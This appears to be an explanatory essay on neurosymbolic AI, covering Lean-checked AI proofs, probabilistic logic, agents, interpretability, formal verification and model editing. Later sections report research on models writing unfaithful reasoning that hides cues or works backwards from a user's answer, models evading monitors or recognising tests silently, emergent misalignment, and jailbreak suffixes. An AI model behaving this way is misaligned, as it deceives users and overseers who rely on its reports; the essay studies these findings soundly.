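Proof checkers became much more important in 2026, when AI models began to settle famous open problems faster than mathematicians could read the proofs. One example is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions, and how many edges one must follow to get from one corner to another. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that this distance is never more than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, so its limit is three, which is the distance between its farthest corners. Francisco Santos disproved Hirsch's proposal in 2010 with a shape that exceeds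 the limit by about 5%. That left open the polynomial version, which allows a larger limit as long as it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions.

In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that no such limit exists. This matters for the simplex method, a standard way to solve optimization problems. The textbook form of the method moves from corner to corner, and Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this form therefore cannot always be fast. The practical effect is small because working versions use tricks that the textbook form leaves out. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the smallest shape in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions.

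Huiberts, a specialist in the field, had not looked at the proof but wrote, "I see they have a Lean certificate so I believe the claim." Without a checker, experts might have needed months to reach the same confidence in a 57-page paper. The certificate does not show how the proof was found, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the work took or how far people steered it. Lean clearly helped people trust the result, but its contribution to finding it is unclear.

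In at least one case, the decisive contribution was an idea rather than a search. Mathematicians had long wanted to know how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's model has since ruled out five. It proved that any colouring with five colours would yield another with a special regularity, and that no colouring of that kind exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model found a bigger network. Lean has checked the model's proof too.

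A certificate covers only the statement that someone wrote in Lean, which may be narrower than the accompanying paper:

- In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis. This held that satisfiability takes exponential time even when every clause has at most three alternatives. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the version in Lean gives a slightly slower algorithm than the paper does. Either version is enough to disprove the hypothesis, so minimum running times that researchers had derived from it, including some for planning, have lost their support.
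- In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted one such space, which settles the conjecture, while the papers also state that there are infinitely many.

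The Lean statement can also differ from what people meant. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a false statement into a true one. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

Not every AI result comes with a certificate. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". Some results don't need a certificate because they are easy to check. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a July 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that fit into a single social media post. Checking it meant doing one calculation and confirming that two inputs give the same output.

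### Logic that training can adjust

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. This provides no gradient for backpropagation, so a network can learn from Lean only by trial and error. Other systems replace yes and no with probabilities or degrees of truth, so that backpropagation can trace an error in a conclusion back through the rules and adjust the network.

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with probabilities. In its best-known task, the system sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training examples state only the sum, never the digits. A network gives the probability that an image shows each digit, and a person writes the rule:

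If digit(A, i) and digit(B, j), then sum(A, B, i + j)

Suppose the correct sum is 3. Four pairs of digits add up to 3, so the probability of that answer is

P(sum = 3) = Σᵢ P(A = i) × P(B = 3 − i), for i from 0 to 3

| Digits | Probability for image A | Probability for image B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
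| 3 and 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.37, so the loss is −ln 0.37 = 0.99. Raising the probability that A is a 1 by a small amount raises the total by 0.5 times that amount, because B is a 2 with probability 0.5. Raising the probability that A is a 2 by the same amount raises the total by only 0.2 times that amount, because B is a 1 with probability 0.2. Backpropagation therefore pushes the network mainly towards classifying A as a 1 and B as a 2, although nobody has labelled either image.

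The network recognizes the digits, and the rule, which needs no training, adds them. A programmer can replace the plus sign with a minus sign, or write rules for longer numbers, and keep the same network. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 100 for two single digits to 100 million for two four-digit numbers, so larger tasks need shortcuts or approximations.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic instead. Take the rule that every penguin is a bird, and suppose a network gives a picture 0.9 for "penguin" but only 0.6 for "bird". One common formula gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, and training adds the missing 0.36 to the loss. Scaraggi and colleagues call this loss constraining. The rule only influences training, so the finished network can still break it. DeepProbLog gives a stronger guarantee because it applies its rule to every answer.

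### Reasoning shortcuts

A system can apply a correct rule, give correct answers and still have the wrong concepts. Suppose that every training example for the addition task happens to pair an even digit with an odd one. A network could then read each even digit as one too high and each odd digit as one too low:

| Images | What the network reads | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 | 7, correct |
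| 8 and 1 | 9 and 0 | 9, correct |
| 2 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 8, should be 6 |

The two errors cancel whenever one digit is even and the other is odd, so the network scores perfectly in training while misreading every image. The mistake appears only with a pair like 2 and 4. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed such failures in 2023 under the name "reasoning shortcuts".

In one published example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that confuses the two will still stop at the right times. But if someone reuses it in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on when a pedestrian is in the road. This is a case of the symbol grounding problem, because the word "pedestrian" in the rules does not stand for pedestrians, even though the rules look reassuring to anyone who reads them.

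More varied training can rule out some shortcuts. If an example contains two images of a 2, both get the same reading and the sum is 4, so the network has to read each as a 2. Training on products as well as sums also works in this case, since 2 × 5 is 10 but 3 × 4 is 12. Labeling some of the digits is the most direct remedy, but it gives up part of the method's advantage. In more realistic tasks, it is hard to know whether any shortcuts remain, and accuracy on the final answers does not reveal them.

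### Language models that run ordinary programs

The most widely used combination is also the simplest. A language model writes code or asks for a tool, and ordinary software runs it. Suppose a user tells a programming agent that an online shop charges postage twice:

1. The software sends the model the complaint and a list of tools, such as searching the files, editing them and running commands.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, perhaps to search for "postage".
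3. The software parses the request, checks that the user allows it, runs the search and adds the results to the model's text.
4. The model finds two places that add the charge, asks to delete one, and then asks to run the shop's tests.
5. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. The loop ends when it writes a reply without a further request.

The network predicts where the fault is and how to fix it. The search, the programming language and the tests are symbolic and return exact results.

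In 2022 Luyu Gao and colleagues tested how much a Python interpreter helps a language model solve the GSM8K school math problems. An OpenAI model got 65.6% right when it wrote out its steps in words and 72.0% when it wrote a program for the interpreter to run. When the researchers replaced some of the numbers with much larger ones, the scores fell to 23.1% and 61.2%. The interpreter thus helped much more when the arithmetic was hard, but it could not help when the model set up the wrong calculation.

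### Is Claude Code a neurosymbolic system?

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. The leak contained nearly 2,000 files, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. A month later, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argued that the leak proved Claude Code to be neurosymbolic. At its centre he found 3,167 lines of code with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, which he called "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and that this vindicates what he has advocated for 25 years.

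Critics answer that conventional software around a model is not symbolic AI. Almost every program, including payroll systems and video games, contains if-then branches. Programmers who examined the leaked code found that the section Marcus singled out deals largely with routine tasks such as logging in, usage limits and interruptions. XCON's rules, by contrast, contained the knowledge of how to configure a computer.

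The symbolic parts of AlphaGeometry and Claude Code differ in how much they can do without a neural network. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine still solves 14 of 30 Olympiad problems without the language model. Claude Code cannot fix any bugs without a model, because the branches in its code control when the model acts and what it may do but contain almost no knowledge of programming.

Marcus makes a better argument when he also counts Code Interpreter, which lets a model run programs, as neurosymbolic, because a symbolic system then does an important part of the work. He is right under the ordinary definition, and such tools can improve a model's results. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo real software faults to repair. It fixed 1.3% when it received relevant files and had to answer at once, and 12.5% when it could search, edit and run the code.

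His claim about scaling is much weaker. In later runs of the same test, many models used the same minimal agent, about 100 lines long, on a subset of faults that people had confirmed were solvable. GPT-4o, from 2024, fixed about 22% of them, and the best models of late 2025 fixed about 74%. The surrounding program was the same, so the improvement came from the models. A model needs some way to run code, but it evidently does not need 486 branch points to program well.

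Marcus treats Claude Code as only a starting point. He calls its symbolic code a mess and wants systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. Claude Code offers little support for that part of his programme, because the model chooses the steps and writes most of the symbolic expressions.

### Can symbol manipulation be learned?

An older dispute about where the ability to use symbols comes from underlies this one. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), Browning and LeCun wrote that the real question was whether people must build symbol manipulation into a system or the system can learn it. They dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code that implements a network makes it a hybrid.

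Browning and LeCun thought that neural networks could learn to manipulate symbols. They saw symbols mainly as cultural inventions for communication, such as words, numerals and maps, which people master with general learning abilities. They argued that most thinking does not use symbols, so a built-in symbolic module would force all reasoning through an unnecessary bottleneck. They admitted that the networks of the time did not manipulate symbols reliably. But critics had said several times before that neural networks could not advance further, and had been wrong each time.

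In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how it works afterwards, so "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He had never denied that symbol manipulation might be learnable, but he thought it more likely that people are born with it, or with something that makes it easy to acquire, because babies pick up abstract patterns long before school. He added that built-in structure had helped networks too, as with the sliding filters in LeCun's own image networks. He also argued that past success was a poor guide to the future, especially since networks failed so consistently and, for example, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers.

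Marcus divided systems into those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it, and those that cannot. In 2022 he put current networks in the last group, with some caveats. That now looks wrong, because ordinary training has given language models attention heads that handle variables, at least approximately, and a standard transformer has learned to combine invented words without error. Browning and LeCun were therefore right on the main question, although models' mistakes in long arithmetic show that what they learn is not an exact symbol system. These results don't affect Marcus's argument about babies, since language models train on vastly more text than any child hears.

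Many researchers sided with Marcus as recently as 2025. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and more than 60% thought human-level reasoning would require a substantial share of symbolic methods. The survey preceded language models' gold at the Olympiad and the mathematical results of 2026. The Olympiad result counts against the majority view for competition mathematics, since OpenAI's model had no tools. The 2026 results are harder to interpret, because a model that writes its own Lean proofs could support either side.

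## Which systems can people inspect, verify and correct?

People who rely on an AI system may want to inspect it to find out what it does and why, verify it by proving that it always stays within stated limits, or correct one mistake without causing others. All three are easier with symbolic systems than with subsymbolic ones, but the advantage shrinks as symbolic systems grow.

### Reading a set of rules

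A rule may be easy to read on its own, but its effect depends on the other rules. Suppose an online shop works out each bill with three rules, in this order:

1. If the customer has a voucher, take 10% off the total.
2. If the total is at least $50, make postage free.
3. If postage is not free, add $5.

A customer with a voucher orders goods for $55. The discount lowers the total to $49.50, which is too little for free postage, so the customer pays $5 postage and the bill is $54.50. If the goods cost $56, the discounted total is $50.40 and postage is free. The larger order costs $4.10 less, although this isn't written in any single rule. Swapping rules 1 and 2 lowers the first bill to $49.50 and moves the drop in price to orders of $50.

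A person can check every pair of rules in a system with three rules, but XCON's 6,200 rules formed about 19 million pairs, and some effects depend on three or more rules. People can therefore explain a large symbolic system's result afterwards more easily than they can predict it. The program can record every rule it applied, and the record is complete because nothing else influenced the result.

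### Looking inside a network

A network's numbers are just as visible, but they have no labels, and a single unit often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units, so it represents them as overlapping patterns, each spread over many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It learns to rebuild the first network's vector x as a sum:

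x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a pattern called a feature, each z is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Almost all the strengths must be zero for any input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used four times as many features as the vector has numbers and let only 64 be active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set its strength to a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

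Attribution graphs show how features affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made them for Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They trained a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once.
2. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the substitute's results differed from the model's.
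3. They calculated how much each active feature influenced later ones. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, this is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of its link to the later feature. An activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give an influence of 1.5.
4. They removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

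These examples were chosen from the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the method takes the attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues warned that an audit with these tools could easily miss a dangerous process.

Sparse autoencoders also leave a lot out. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), publicly released autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, missed 6% to 53% of the variation in the model's vectors, depending on the layer. Better figures can be misleading. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders accounted for 99.96% of the variation in the vectors of another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, but a few enormous values caused about 99.9% of that variation to lie along one direction. The autoencoders reproduced this direction almost perfectly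 and missed 33% of the remaining variation.

The features can also depend on chance. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that 47 of the 50 most influential features had no counterpart when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Handling the dominant direction separately largely fixed this but recovered only part of the missing variation.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and could study the original units directly. He estimated that about 90% of the units in one language model have one main job, counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by having AI agents write short descriptions of units. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a unit would respond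 to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. In a harder test, simulating each unit from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

Understanding each unit is also only part of understanding the whole network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units each of 23 models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need more units, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models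 work.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte of weights may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Size is also a problem for large rule bases, though their parts have meanings. Two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would concentrate on practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards finding the causes of specific cases of bad behaviour.

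### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

Reading a language model's written steps is much easier than tracing its features, but the steps may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test this by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer and checking whether the written steps mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models either a suggested answer or example questions whose correct option was always A. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers checked mentioned the cue.

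Models trained to reason at length are more likely than other models to mention what influenced their answers, but they still often leave it out. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to show how such reasoning can arise. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and added that the user had got 4. The model cannot calculate such a cosine without a tool. It gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to get this value. The true cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

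Written steps are more informative when a model cannot solve the problem without them, because they must then contain the intermediate results. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor on such tasks. But this protection weakens as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

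*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a model's internal vectors into text. One copy of the model describes a vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Both are trained to make the rebuilt vector match the original. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention it. The training does not reward the descriptions for being true, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

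### What a proof about a program establishes

A formal proof about a program shows that every run satisfying certain assumptions meets a written specification. For a sorting program, the specification might be that the output is in ascending order, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, which is easy to forget.

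Tests cover only the cases that someone tries. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million tests have a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that such failures can become much more common when conditions change. For example, a model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032.

Proofs have worked well for some conventional programs. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Most of it has a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 errors in the other compilers. In CompCert they found a few errors in the unproved parts, but none in the proved part after about six years of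 processor time. The proof still assumes that the processor works as its manual describes.

People can prove things about a symbolic AI system in the same way, since its rules have exact meanings. For instance, a proof about the shop's bills could show that no customer ever pays more than the price of the goods plus $5. Solvers can settle many practical questions about programs, though no procedure can settle every question about every program.

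### Adversarial examples

Small changes to an input can fool both kinds of system. A spammer who writes "w1nner" gets past a rule that looks for "winner". Anyone who reads the rule can foresee this trick, but the changes that fool neural networks are much harder to predict.

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image networks misclassify pictures with changes too small for people to notice. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation the next year. If an attacker changes every input by a small amount ε, always in the direction that raises the score, a unit's total changes by

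ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a system classifies an image by multiplying each of its 150,000 colour values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight and adding the results. The weights have an average size of 0.01. Changing each value by 0.004, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, shifts the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6 if every change pushes the total in the same direction. That can easily be enough to change the classification. In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a network was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. After a change too small to see, it was 99.3% confident that the picture showed a gibbon.

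Similar attacks work outside vision. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that adding certain strings of apparent nonsense to a prompt made chatbots answer harmful requests. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays Go far better than any person. One member of the team, a strong amateur, then learned the program's strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

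Developers can make networks more robust by including such attacks in training, but only a proof about every input within some range can show that no attack remains in that range.

### Putting bounds on a network's output

Verifiers calculate the highest and lowest values that each unit can reach. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise, as units in many modern networks do. The first unit's total is x, the second's is x − 2, and the network's output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The verifier must prove that the output stays above 0.5 whenever x is between 1 and 3.

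| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Bounds on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 to 3 | x | x − 2 | exactly 2 |

The calculation in the first row doesn't prove the claim. It gives a lowest output of 0 because it combines the first unit's lowest value with the second's highest, and these never occur together. Splitting the problem at x = 2, where the second unit switches on, removes the error. Below 2 the second unit is off and the output is x, and above 2 the output is x − (x − 2) = 2. The output is therefore always between 1 and 2, so the claim is true.

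Each unit in a neural network that might be on or off can double the number of cases a verifier has to check, so 30 such units can require checking about a billion. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-hard in general. Their verifier, Reluplex, handled networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden units. It proved several safety properties and found an input that violated another.

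Newer verifiers calculate tighter bounds and split only where necessary. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won the field's annual competition and can verify some image networks with millions of weights. The 2022 competition included a network with 138 million weights, although many of the problems allowed only a few pixels to change. The largest Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, almost 3,000 times as many. A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows how to write a formal specification for most of what people want from a chatbot, such as not misleading its users.

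Another method scales better but gives only a statistical guarantee. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues ran a network on many randomly altered copies of an image and took the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the original image can alter it. There is a tiny chance that this guarantee is wrong because the random copies were unrepresentative. The method uses only the network's outputs, so a larger network just takes longer to run.

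### Changing one rule or one fact

Correcting a wrong fact in a database takes one edit. If parent(Bob, Cara) should be parent(Bob, Dan), changing it also corrects the answer to "Who is Ann's grandchild?", because the system works out the answer when someone asks. A system that has already stored grandparent(Ann, Cara) must delete that too. Truth maintenance systems, developed since the 1970s, record which facts each conclusion depends on so that they can remove outdated conclusions automatically. Rules are harder to correct than facts because a new rule can interact with old ones, as XCON's upkeep and the shop's postage show.

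In a network, a single fact has no entry of its own. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a method called ROME in 2022, which treats one table of weights, W, as a memory. A vector k for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, goes in, and a vector of information about the subject comes out. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the editor calculates the vector v that would produce this answer and changes W so that k now gives v. In the simplest version of this edit, the output for any other subject k′ changes by

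(v − Wk) × (k · k′) / (k · k)

If the Eiffel Tower's vector is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), the Louvre gets 60% of the change. ROME reduces such overlaps by accounting for which vectors are common, but it can't eliminate them all.

The method works well on direct questions. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one every time, and in 96% of cases when the researchers reworded the question. For related subjects whose facts should have stayed the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edits.

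Other tests found larger problems:

- **Consequences.** In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J and asked questions that required combining them with others. A model with a new British prime minister, for example, should also name a new prime minister's spouse. After ROME's edits, the model recalled about 90% of the new facts but answered fewer than 10% of the combined questions when it did not write out its steps.
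- **Spillover.** The same year, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that merely mentioning the edited fact before a question about a related subject made models much more likely to give the new answer wrongly.
- **General damage.** In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to produce sensible text. Researchers soon traced this to a detail of the program and fixed it, but long series of edits still degraded models.

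Later in 2024, Junfeng Fang and colleagues reduced the damage by restricting edits to directions that are nearly absent from the vectors for a large sample of other facts. In the example, the edit would change the response to the Eiffel Tower only along a direction at right angles to the Louvre's vector.

Further training can change a model's behaviour more broadly, but it also has broader side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave people. For a single fact, it is usually safer to leave the weights alone and put the correction in a symbolic part of the system, either the prompt or a database that the model can search.

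### Proposals for guaranteed safety

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Instead of trying to understand a powerful system from the inside, developers would surround it with three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
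2. A safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof that the system's actions meet the specification according to the world model, or that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

In a warehouse robot's world model, for example, the robot might move at up to 1 metre a second and stop within one second of starting to brake, while people move at up to 2 metres a second. The robot and a person can then get at most 3 metres closer while the robot is braking. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 3 metres, a verifier can prove that it never hits anyone while moving. The proof holds whichever network plans the robot's route, as long as a simple program controls the brakes.

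A child who runs at 4 metres a second can cover 4 metres before the robot stops, so the proof's premise about people is false even though the proof is valid. Andrew Dickson made this objection to the proposal in 2024. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can write an accurate enough model of things like the human body to prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless.

Defenders reply that a world model can be cautious instead of accurate. It could allow for people who run at 10 metres a second, though the robot would then stop more often. Sensors could also check whether the world behaves as the model predicts, and switch the system to a safe mode when it doesn't. This is a good answer for robots, power grids and other systems with a few measurable dangers, but a much weaker one for an AI system that gives advice or does research, because no one can list all the ways it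 might cause harm, let alone find a safe mode that works after the harm has begun.

### Symbols for people instead of machines

Sun expects symbols to matter less for how AI works and more for how people specify and check what it does. Even if self-driving cars no longer needed traffic lights, the lights would remain as signals between cars and people, because a pedestrian cannot inspect the internal models of hundreds of cars and a city cannot write laws about those models. Sun argues that people will likewise write specifications, contracts and regulations in symbols, because human memory and attention will stay limited however capable AI becomes.

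Mathematics already works partly like this, since people can read a theorem's statement and let Lean check the proof. The proposal for guaranteed safety divides the work in the same way. But symbols are also still part of how AI systems learn and solve problems. Lean supplies the reward in training, and models write programs and notes to solve problems even when no person will read them. The newest models can reason without writing, which supports Sun's prediction better but also makes them harder to check.

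Sun adds that a useful explanation need not reproduce everything a system computes, as long as it helps people understand and predict the system. But the experiments with hints show how easily an explanation can fail to do this, because when the reasoning leaves out the hint, readers cannot predict that removing the hint would change the answer.

A symbolic interface also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. Scaraggi and colleagues support using symbols as a shared language, but they cite an analysis of 370 experimental results by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Most of these experiments did not involve formal specifications, so they test Sun's argument only indirectly, but they suggest that showing people more information is not enough.

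Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a planned system that would use a network to find faults in welds and a graph of readable rules to trace their causes. If the network classifies a fault as porosity (small holes in the metal), the rules might link it to the welder moving too fast. Engineers will be able to add rules and overrule the network. Readable rules will not help an engineer, however, if the network mistakes a scratch for porosity. The project has not yet reported results.
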